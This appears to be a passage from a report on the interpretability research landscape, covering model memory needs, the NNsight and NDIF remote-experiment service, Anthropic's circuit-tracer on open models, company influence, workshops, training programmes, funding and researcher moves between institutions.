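| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Trained SAEs and transcoders | Google DeepMind | Google |

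### Why open weights are not enough

Permission to download a model is no use to a group without a machine that can hold it. Computers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so

memory in bytes = 2 × number of weights

The table applies this to four sizes of model and assumes processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

| Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Processors needed |
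|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) | 16 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 810 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 70 |

These are minimums, because activations and gradients take up memory too. A typical server holds eight such processors, so Llama 3.1 405B needs two servers and a trillion-weight model needs four. Researchers then have to split the model across machines and adapt their experiment to the split. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves the memory but slightly alters the calculations the researchers want to study.

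Kimi K3, which NVIDIA lists as downloadable, uses only some of its weights for each token. This saves computing time but little memory, since the next token may need different weights.

Organisations other than the big developers can work with models this large if they have the money. Goodfire published an account in February 2026 of collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, and announced a new round of investment the same month. A doctoral student would need 25 expensive processors to run a first experiment. Costs like these help explain why most of the papers in Fiotto-Kaufman's survey studied much smaller models.

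### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets many researchers share one loaded copy of a large model. Researchers send their experiments to the computer that holds the model, so the weights can stay there. Northeastern University (2024) announced a $9 million grant for NDIF from the National Science Foundation. The foundation's own announcement described the service as giving researchers "a capability currently unavailable in academia".

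Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate the method with Llama 3.1 8B and the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". The researcher writes a few lines of code on a laptop. The code selects three neurons (394, 5490 and 8929) in layer 16, sets their activations to 10 at the last word, and marks the model's output to be saved.

NNsight records these lines as an intervention graph before running them. The graph lists each operation, the values it needs from the model, and where its result goes back in. The connections can only go forwards. An experiment can't use an activation from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the earlier layer has already finished.

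The laptop then sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. If the model is too big for one processor, each processor that holds part of the weights receives the whole graph. The server runs Llama on the sentence, overwrites the three activations at layer 16, and runs the later layers on the altered values. Other people can run experiments on the same loaded model at the same time without interference, because each graph changes only its own user's run and not the shared weights.

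Finally, NDIF returns only the values marked for saving. In this example, those are the model's scores for the next token, and the laptop picks the token with the highest score. With the three neurons altered, the model completes the sentence with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". Someone patching the sentence about the keys could do more of the computation on the server and get back a single number, the agreement gap.

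Returning so little data makes the service fast. Petals, an earlier system, spread a model over volunteers' computers, but it had to send activations to the researcher's machine and back whenever an experiment changed them. In a direct comparison, NDIF was much faster than Petals at patching and about equally fast at running the model without changes. Another test used a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. The time to load a model on a dedicated machine grew almost in proportion to its size, while the delay from communicating with NDIF stayed roughly the same. NDIF was faster for models with three billion weights or more.

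The university system, NDIF, improves on Anthropic's similar system, Garçon, by letting users share one copy of a model. Anthropic's researchers each need a separate copy because Garçon lets them insert any code they like, which makes sharing unsafe. NDIF avoids this problem by accepting only graphs. This comparison relies on a 2021 description of Garçon, and Anthropic may have changed the system since.

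### What NDIF offers now

In June 2026 the project's home page, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed four models, all free to use for research. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, were "warm", so users probably have to wait for them to load. In late 2025 NDIF (2025) recruited researchers to test loading other models on request, including checkpoints from training. The home page now advertises loading on demand.

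The models that NDIF keeps ready are rather old. Meta released the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months. NDIF's hardware also limits the size of the models it can run. It has one server with eight H200 processors and six servers with four smaller processors each. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, which gives the large server about 1,130 gigabytes. That is enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight, but a trillion-weight model would need nearly twice as much.

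NDIF users don't need their own hardware to run a model, but for some models they still need a company's permission. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that NNsight has to download a description of the model from Hugging Face before it can send a request, and the model's developer (Meta, for Llama) decides who may download it.

NDIF does not host closed models such as Claude or GPT. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the same system without giving up secrecy, because users send graphs and never handle the weights. A company would still have to limit which activations a graph can return, since activations can reveal the weights.

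### An Anthropic method on other people's models

Anthropic's attribution graphs show how outsiders can take over a method that began inside a company. When Anthropic published the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, nobody outside the company could repeat the work on that model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that draws the same kind of graph for open-weight models. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library, with two of the original researchers as mentors, and Decode Research built the web interface on Neuronpedia. The first release worked on small Gemma and Llama models, and its Gemma graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope.

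In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. None of the five organisations is a university, though one of the researchers, Hanna, was also at the University of Amsterdam. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic's staff had spent considerable time helping the others use the method correctly. Four teams then divided the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder.

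The joint review, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, reports that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. EleutherAI wrote its own library, and Goodfire made a version for internal use. Like Haiku, the much weaker Gemma 2 2B completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by activating features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". Both models also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

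Other experiments went beyond repetition. Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how Llama 3.2 1B reads "Because the suspect changed the file", which could be a complete clause or the beginning of "Because the suspect changed, the file was discarded". They found features that mark the ends of clauses, and changing them altered how the model continued the text. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found some features that raise the probability of larger numbers only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and others that favour large numbers whatever the first year is. It also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. These findings differed somewhat from the mechanism Hanna had described in GPT-2 using an earlier method.

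The review describes several faults in the method. Subhash Kantamneni and a colleague had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead showed features for particular combinations of numbers, as if the model were using a lookup table. The transcoders may reproduce the model's answers while breaking up the structure that produces them. A graph also explains only one prompt at a time, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, reconstruction errors accounted for so much of the result that the researchers couldn't trace the important steps.

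For groups with little computing power, the comparison of transcoders may be the most useful part of the review. Anthropic's original features each contribute to the neuron blocks of their own layer and every later one. A model with *n* layers therefore needs

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1) / 2

sets of output weights. A simpler transcoder, whose features contribute to one layer only, needs *n*. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so the numbers are 78 and 12. For an 80-layer model such as Llama 3.1 70B, they are 3,240 and 80. Lindsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's version was generally better but that the simpler one was "not dramatically worse". Outsiders can thus do most of what the method allows at a much lower price, at least on the small models in the comparison.

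Outsiders still face other costs, such as storage. Researchers usually shuffle activations before training a transcoder on them, and storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-weight Llama model takes over 130 terabytes. EleutherAI and others found that training without shuffling made little difference to the final result, so they could avoid most of this storage. Anthropic could have found this too, but a group that can't afford the storage has more reason to check.

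Outside developers have continued to improve circuit-tracer. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced that it could use NNsight to reach a model's activations, so it is no longer limited to a list of selected models. Researchers can add another model by describing briefly where its parts are, provided they have transcoders for it. The main contributors to that release were Hanna, Chanin and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of NDIF. A team at Fudan University has also released a version that makes attention interpretable, which addresses a gap in Anthropic's original method.

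### Wider ability and company influence

Usage figures suggest that the tools have enabled more people to do this research. In June 2026, NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online community. However, researchers can run NNsight on their own computers, so the number of papers that needed NDIF's hardware may be much smaller. By August 2025, ten weeks after circuit-tracer came out, people had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Visitors can make a graph in a browser by typing a sentence, so the count is a better measure of public interest than of research.

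Outsiders' use of the tools is better evidence. Wu and colleagues at Stanford used Gemma Scope to show that SAEs steer models poorly compared with prompts, and Lin then added features to Neuronpedia to display their results. A company that wanted only to promote its method would be unlikely to give its critics the materials. Fudan University has also trained a large collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, so Google is no longer the only source of them.

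A sceptic could still argue that companies decide what outsiders work on. Of the nine featured releases on Neuronpedia's home page, Anthropic or its fellows made five and Google DeepMind made two. The site hosts 43 models, including 21 versions of Google's Gemma and 12 of Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers have a reason to study Gemma when its SAEs are free and ready to use, even if another model would suit their question better.

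These counts don't show what the researchers would have done otherwise. Neuronpedia exists mainly to display features, so it gives prominence to the companies that produce the largest collections. Most of its other releases come from universities, non-profits and individuals, including five from Chanin. TransformerLens and NNsight also let researchers choose their own methods. The worry applies more to Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer, which make one family of methods much easier to use than the alternatives.

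Google DeepMind's choices make that worry more reasonable. In March 2025 its interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after they did badly against simple probes, which outsiders can use without a large released collection. That December it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of more than 64 million features, with Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan among its authors. This gave outsiders a lot of free material for a method the team had partly moved away from. McDougall and colleagues reasonably explain the release by saying that many researchers were already using SAEs and transcoders to study circuits. Still, a student who starts with Gemma Scope 2 because it is free may spend a year on questions that its makers now consider less promising.

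Money could create a more direct kind of dependence. In March 2025, Neuronpedia acknowledged several charitable funds and OpenAI's former Superalignment team, but not Anthropic. Its first collaboration with Anthropic, circuit-tracer, came out that May. Neuronpedia now lists Anthropic among its supporters but doesn't say how much the company gives. NDIF lists no companies among its supporters, but it relies heavily on the US government.

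Because the code is open, other people could in principle take over if a project lost its funding or became too close to a sponsor. Few people seem to be preparing to do this with NDIF. In January 2026 the software that runs its server had 13 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Neuronpedia's code had 98 in April. Such copies are easy to make and often go unused. A rival to NDIF would also need hardware.

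Neuronpedia has gone further towards independence in its software. It was using NNsight for several models in January 2026, and by August it had built a replacement, interp-engine. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports that interp-engine ran the J-lens on DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times as fast as a standard library, and that checking it against other tools revealed errors in some of those tools. These are the developer's own measurements, but the errors are a good reason to have several tools that do the same job, even if that duplicates some effort.

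The tools cannot replace the models. If Google, Alibaba and Meta stopped releasing weights, outsiders could keep studying the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further and further behind the newest ones. The non-profits Ai2 and EleutherAI trained only three of the 43 models on Neuronpedia, and the largest of the three has 32 billion weights.

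## Whether workshops, training programmes and jobs have joined the communities

Since late 2024, NLP academics and mechanistic researchers have had many more chances to meet, train together and hire each other. In 2023 some of the academics had complained in public that mechanistic researchers ignored their literature, and in late 2024 mechanistic researchers still seldom came to the academics' own workshop, BlackboxNLP.

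### Meetings since 2024

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place in Vienna in July 2024 as part of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The organisers included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Max Tegmark of MIT and Atticus Geiger, an early user of activation patching. They welcomed any work that improved understanding of a model's internals, including software and negative results, even if it didn't resemble earlier mechanistic research.

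Submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* by its programme chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026). The second edition attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third. The table compares these meetings with recent editions of BlackboxNLP and of the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), a regional meeting that began in 2024.

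| Meeting | Date and place | Known size | Organisers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML | July 2024, Vienna | 143 submissions | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Max Tegmark (MIT), Fazl Barez (Oxford) |
| NEMI | 22 August 2025, Northeastern University | | David Bau (Northeastern), Jacob Andreas (MIT), Hima Lakkaraju (Harvard) |
| BlackboxNLP | November 2025, Suzhou | | Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Aaron Mueller and Najoung Kim (Boston University) |
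| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, NeurIPS | 7 December 2025, San Diego | 320 submissions, over 600 attendees | Nanda, Barez, Martin Wattenberg (Harvard), Sarah Wiegreffe |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML | July 2026, Seoul | 801 submissions, room for about 200 posters | Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin, Andrew Lee |
| NEMI | 14 August 2026, Boston University | Over 100 submissions, nearly 300 attendees | Mueller and Naomi Saphra (Boston University), Tamar Rott Shaham (MIT) |

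Several academics who had criticised the newcomers now help to run meetings billed as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote the history of the split together. Wiegreffe is one of the twelve organisers NeurIPS lists for the 2025 workshop, and Saphra was on NEMI's senior committee in 2026. Andreas, who joked in 2023 about reinventing probing, was on that committee in 2025.

The BlackboxNLP workshop now also publishes papers on mechanistic methods. The *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (edited by Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) include a paper on circuit-tracer, and two of its four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, work at Anthropic. Another paper presents CE-Bench, a test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and its results agree fairly well with those of SAEBench. A third uses SAE features to stop models from leaking email addresses they have memorised.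 In one experiment, this reduced leakage from 5.15 per cent to zero while preserving over 99.4 per cent of the model's usefulness.

Some of the papers combine the two traditions. Stefan Arnold and Rene Gröbner asked how Gemma 2 continues a sentence that ends in "with", where the next words could describe either the action or the object. Linguists have long studied this ambiguity. Using methods familiar to mechanistic researchers, Arnold and Gröbner looked for attention heads that favoured one reading, then changed the strength of a single head, which shifted the balance between the two readings.

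But the circuit-tracer paper is weaker evidence of contact than it looks, because its first author, Michael Hanna, was already at the University of Amsterdam and may have taken Anthropic's method to a venue he knew. The two main workshops also have different leaders. None of the seven editors of the BlackboxNLP proceedings was among the twelve organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop held a month later.

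NEMI has done more to connect them, because Kim and Mueller have helped to run both NEMI and BlackboxNLP. NEMI (2025) was meant to bring together academic and industry researchers from the region. Its schedule included several rounds of team matching and a session on NNsight and NDIF. All eight members of the student and senior committees came from universities, but one of the four keynote speakers, Lee Sharkey, came from the company Goodfire. NEMI (2026) had the same aim and opened registration to anyone interested, whatever their experience.

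Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) describes visitors from New York, Pennsylvania and California, and a few from Britain and the Netherlands. It mentions scientists from universities and industry but doesn't give the number of each. Professors from the region held a panel on what interpretability and the natural sciences could learn from each other, a subject with no obvious connection to AI products or catastrophic risk.

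Submission numbers may overstate the field's growth. The share of papers with a single author rose from about 9 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026, and Arditi and colleagues found that these papers tended to contain more AI-generated text than average. They used Pangram, a program that detects such text from its style, so they can't tell how much AI contributed to the research itself. Most of the growth came from papers with more than one author, which rose from about 130 to about 609, though AI tools probably helped to produce many of those too.

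### Who gets to take part

Most of the new workshops are non-archival, meaning they don't formally publish the papers they accept. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited unfinished work, papers under review at another conference and papers that ICML had already accepted. An academic can therefore present a result there and still publish it somewhere that counts towards a degree or a promotion. Company researchers can show work in progress without preparing it for a journal.

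The rule makes it easy for people from both communities to attend, but it also means that acceptance brings little academic credit. BlackboxNLP publishes proceedings, so a doctoral student who needs citable papers has a reason to prefer it, whereas someone at a company may hardly care. This could help keep the two audiences apart. Attendance and submission figures are also hard to add up, because the same non-archival paper can appear at several meetings.

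The Actionable Interpretability workshop, held at ICML in July 2025, accepted papers by two routes. New work went through anonymous review and remained non-archival. Papers already accepted by ICML needed only a quick check that they suited the workshop's theme, which was how interpretability could solve practical problems. The organisers also asked for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and for arguments that interpretability need not be practical. At least one author had to attend in person for a paper to get a spotlight talk, so a student who could not afford to travel could have a paper accepted but could not give the talk.

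Space is another limit. The 2026 mechanistic workshop had room for about 200 posters in Seoul and accepted further good papers as virtual posters. This is fairer than rejecting them for lack of room, but virtual presenters miss the corridor conversations that lead to joint projects and job offers.

Open submission also has drawbacks. Arditi and colleagues rejected 59 papers before review because a person judged the abstract incomprehensible or found serious fabrication in the references, but reviewers still complained about the time they spent on careless AI-generated papers. Some reviewers apparently used AI themselves, since Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged the whole text of 17 per cent of reviews. Among 24 heavily AI-generated papers with at least one AI-generated review and one human review, scores were on average 1.38 points higher in the AI-generated reviews.

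Organisers may respond by making submission harder, which could hurt people outside established groups. In a discussion of the analysis, someone involved with the journal TMLR described its new quotas. A researcher who writes only single-author papers may submit two a year, while one whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Active reviewers and editors may submit twice as many. The quotas are meant to stop careless mass submission, but they are strictest for independent researchers with no co-authors. Arditi and colleagues prefer to publish the names on rejected papers after review, so that people who submit poor work risk their reputations. Under that policy, a lone researcher could still submit as much good work as they liked.

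Invitation-only meetings avoid all these problems because the hosts choose the guests. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic brought together academics and company researchers for "Interpretability: the next 5 years" and asked them to contribute short discussion documents. A small group can discuss priorities in more detail than a crowd of 600. The hosts evidently invited some people who disagreed with them, since Potts wrote in his document that interpretability had yet to produce a safety success. But researchers the two companies didn't know about had no way to apply. Potts helped a little by posting his draft publicly to start a wider discussion.

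Funders can shape such meetings too. The organising committee of *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, includes the mathematician Terence Tao, Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Alexander Oldenziel of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Having a funder on the committee may help researchers with good ideas get money quickly, but it also gives speakers a reason to consider what the funder wants to hear.

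### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme

Workshops last a day, while training programmes put people from different institutions on the same project for months. MATS, an independent programme for AI safety research, and Anthropic's fellowship both select participants competitively, pay them and contribute to their computing costs. MATS divides its participants into streams led by mentors. According to MATS, the research phase in summer 2024 ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and covered governance and model testing as well as interpretability.

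A MATS project can combine a company mentor, university students and an open model, as the MIT study critical of SAE probes did under Nanda's supervision. The study's publication is good evidence that company mentors don't always steer students away from awkward findings, though this was an easy case because Nanda's team was reaching the same conclusion.

MATS participants later built parts of the field's infrastructure. One from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. MATS also counts the list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues as part of its output, because co-author Joseph Miller was a MATS fellow.

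Anthropic's fellowship works similarly, but the mentors work at the company. Fellows wrote circuit-tracer and worked on AuditBench. Those who wrote circuit-tracer could ask the inventors of attribution graphs why a graph looked wrong, which is often more useful than more documentation. Neither project required Anthropic to make Claude's internals public, and anyone could continue the work after the fellowship ended.

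Anthropic presumably benefits from seeing how fellows work before offering them jobs. Fellows who don't stay take their knowledge of the method elsewhere. To find out which effect is larger, the programmes would need to follow entire cohorts for several years, including people who leave AI research. They would also need to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since people who win competitive places would often have done well anyway.

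Much of the contact between the communities seems to go through a few mentors. Nanda supervised the MIT study, helped to organise the first two mechanistic workshops and advised the Stanford group behind AxBench. One well-connected person can introduce many people quickly. But if the same few people choose the students and run the meetings, their view of which questions are promising can spread through the whole field, and a few job changes would be enough to break the connection between the communities.

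### Who pays for the research

Readers can often learn more about a paper's funding from its acknowledgements than from its affiliations. Haklay and colleagues, who compared an AI agent's explanations of circuits with human ones, thank nine funding sources. The eight researchers work at the Technion, Northeastern, MIT and Boston University, and one also has a position at Harvard.

| Source | Kind of money | What it supported |
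|---|---|---|
| Israel Science Foundation | Public, Israel | The research |
| European Research Council | Public, European Union | The research |
| ARL, the US Army's research laboratory | Military, United States | The research |
| DARPA | Military, United States | The research |
| MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab | Company and university | The research |
| Hyundai Motor Company | Company | The research |
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic | Four of the eight researchers |
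| Council for Higher Education | Public, Israel | A doctoral scholarship for Tal Haklay |
| National Science Foundation | Public, United States | A graduate fellowship for Sana Pandey |

Six of the nine funders are public bodies in three jurisdictions. None develops frontier models, although IBM and Hyundai have commercial interests in AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long funded work on catastrophic risk, so money from the movement concerned with that risk now supports researchers from the older NLP community. Coefficient Giving supported four people, including Belinkov, who has helped organise BlackboxNLP since its 2019 edition.

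The acknowledgements don't give amounts, so readers can't tell a grant that paid for most of the work from one that paid for a conference trip. They also don't show whether anyone changed the research to suit a funder. With nine sources, the group could probably survive losing one, which gives it some protection against pressure, but it has to write nine sets of applications and reports.

The group also depended on frontier companies as a customer. Its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and made 6,382 calls to its research tools, and the group used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about a well-known circuit in GPT-2, it named the attention heads and their functions without running an experiment, presumably because it had memorised them from published papers. The researchers could not inspect the training data to see which other circuits it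 covered, so they tested for memorisation indirectly, by scrambling the experimental results and checking whether the agent's explanations got worse.

Other projects have simpler funding. Apollo Research compiled the list of open problems for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Goodfire and the Enigma Project, a neuroscience and AI initiative at Stanford, sponsored NEMI in 2026. Goodfire had also supplied a keynote speaker the year before and co-hosted the invited meeting with Anthropic. Sponsoring a one-day event is a cheap way for a start-up to meet most of the students it might want to hire. Nothing suggests that Goodfire influenced the programme, but sponsorship can make a small company very visible in a field where universities have little money for events.

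### Moves between universities, companies and start-ups

Published affiliations document a number of moves between institutions:

| Researcher | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | Northeastern University, 2024 | Anthropic |
| Aaron Mueller | Northeastern University, 2024 | Boston University, by 2025 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Outside group that published on SAEs, 2023 | Anthropic, by March 2025 |
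| Jeff Wu | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, by January 2025 |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, 2023 | METR, by January 2025 |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research, January 2025 | Goodfire, by August 2025 |
| Callum McDougall | Anthropic, March 2025 | Google DeepMind, by December 2025 |

These are well-known people whose moves are easy to trace, so the table can't show how common each kind of move is. But it shows that people often move between companies and non-profits, as well as out of universities. Some researchers also hold two positions at once. Belinda Li, for example, lists both MIT and Anthropic.

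Marks and Mueller worked together at Northeastern on sparse feature circuits. Mueller became a professor, and now trains students and helps to run two workshops. Marks went to Anthropic, where he can study models whose inner workings no university can examine. When he left, universities lost a possible doctoral supervisor at a time when many more students than before want to work on interpretability.

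However, he kept sharing his ideas outside the company, later helping to build SAEBench with outside researchers and arguing publicly about what the negative results on SAEs meant. Cunningham's move similarly gave Anthropic someone who had developed SAEs independently. Such moves spread methods in both directions as long as the employer lets people publish. McDougall's move brought experience with attribution graphs from one frontier company to another.

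In the documented cases, most of the people who left universities were early in their careers, so the loss is more likely to cause a shortage of supervisors in five or ten years than empty professorships today. Universities could check by counting how many doctoral applicants in interpretability each supervisor turns away and how many recent graduates in the field take academic posts. If the companies keep hiring most of the best graduates, joint appointments like Li's would partly remedy the shortage, provided the person has time to teach.

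### Counting affiliations on two long author lists

The affiliations listed on two collaborative papers give a rough idea of how institutions mix. Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems, published in January 2025, has 29 authors, and Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey has 27. The table puts each person in one row based on these affiliations. It groups the Max Planck Institute, a public research body, with the universities, and independent research groups with the non-profits.

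| Affiliation | Open problems, 2025 | Survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University only | 9 | 16 |
| Anthropic or Google DeepMind only | 5 | 0 |
| Start-up only | 2 | 6 |
| Non-profit only | 13 | 2 |
| University and company | 0 | 2 |
| University and non-profit | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 27 |

Both papers clearly have authors from different institutions. The differences between their author lists don't show that universities gained ground, because the people in charge had a large effect on who was listed. Apollo Research led the first paper, and six of its 29 authors worked there. Of the survey's 27 authors, 12 came from Oxford or the start-up Martian, the two institutions where Fazl Barez works. Only Stella Biderman and Mor Geva worked on both papers.

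Long author lists would also look mixed by chance. Suppose a share *p* of all researchers work at universities, and a paper has *n* authors picked at random. The probability that the paper has at least one author from a university and at least one from elsewhere is

P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even if 90 per cent of researchers worked at universities, a paper with 27 randomly chosen authors would be mixed 94 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a paper with three. Mixed teams of three or four are therefore much better evidence of everyday collaboration than these two papers.

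Affiliations are also a poor measure of the original divide, which was between research communities. Geva and Nanda work at different kinds of institution but organised the first mechanistic workshop together. The survey's senior advisers include Hassan Sajjad, an editor of the 2020 BlackboxNLP proceedings, and Saphra is another of its 27 authors. Their involvement is better evidence of contact between the two communities than the number of universities on the title page.

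### What has become of the 2023 divide

The clearest change is in what people read. Haklay and colleagues credit activation patching to the two academic groups that used it in 2020, whereas Nanda had credited a later paper in his 2022 guide. They also cite Anthropic's reports and a method first described in a blog post. Barez and colleagues trace the field's history back to the 1960s and devote much of it to the probing studies of 2015 to 2019. In their view, scattered communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". But Belinkov and Andreas co-wrote the first paper and Saphra co-wrote the second, so some of the people who complained about missing citations are now supplying them. A harder test would be whether newcomers with no ties to NLP also cite the earlier work.

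On balance, the old divide among established researchers has narrowed considerably and now shows mainly in where they publish. Newer disagreements don't follow the same lines. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 workshop's programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, which has supporters on both sides of the old divide. Cognitive scientists have also begun to organise. At NeurIPS 2025, CogInterp, a workshop on "cognitive interpretability", ran at the same time as the mechanistic interpretability workshop. Its organisers wanted to explain the thinking between a model's behaviour and its circuits, and blamed the slow adoption of their methods partly on the separation between communities.

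Citation data could test this judgement. A researcher would first assign people to a community by where they published before 2023, so that later mixing couldn't affect the classification. For each year, the researcher would then calculate

R = (share of one group's references that go to the other group) / (the other group's share of the papers available to cite)

If 40 per cent of the earlier interpretability papers came from NLP, but only 20 per cent of the references in mechanistic papers went to them, R, the second share divided by the first, would be 0.5. A rise towards 1 after 2023 would mean that mechanistic researchers had stopped overlooking the NLP literature. The calculation should exclude self-citations. It should also be repeated for NLP papers' references to mechanistic work, because academics may have ignored forum posts just as often. Those posts would have to be counted,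 since they make up a large part of what the mechanistic community wrote before 2023.

A study of co-authorship would also need to compare the results with chance. It would need to look at papers by small teams and separate lasting partnerships from one-off collaborations. If two people from different communities write a second paper after a MATS project or a fellowship has ended, the programme has probably created a working relationship. The ACL's archive and the public records of the machine learning conferences contain most of the necessary data, so a doctoral student could do the study without a company's permission.
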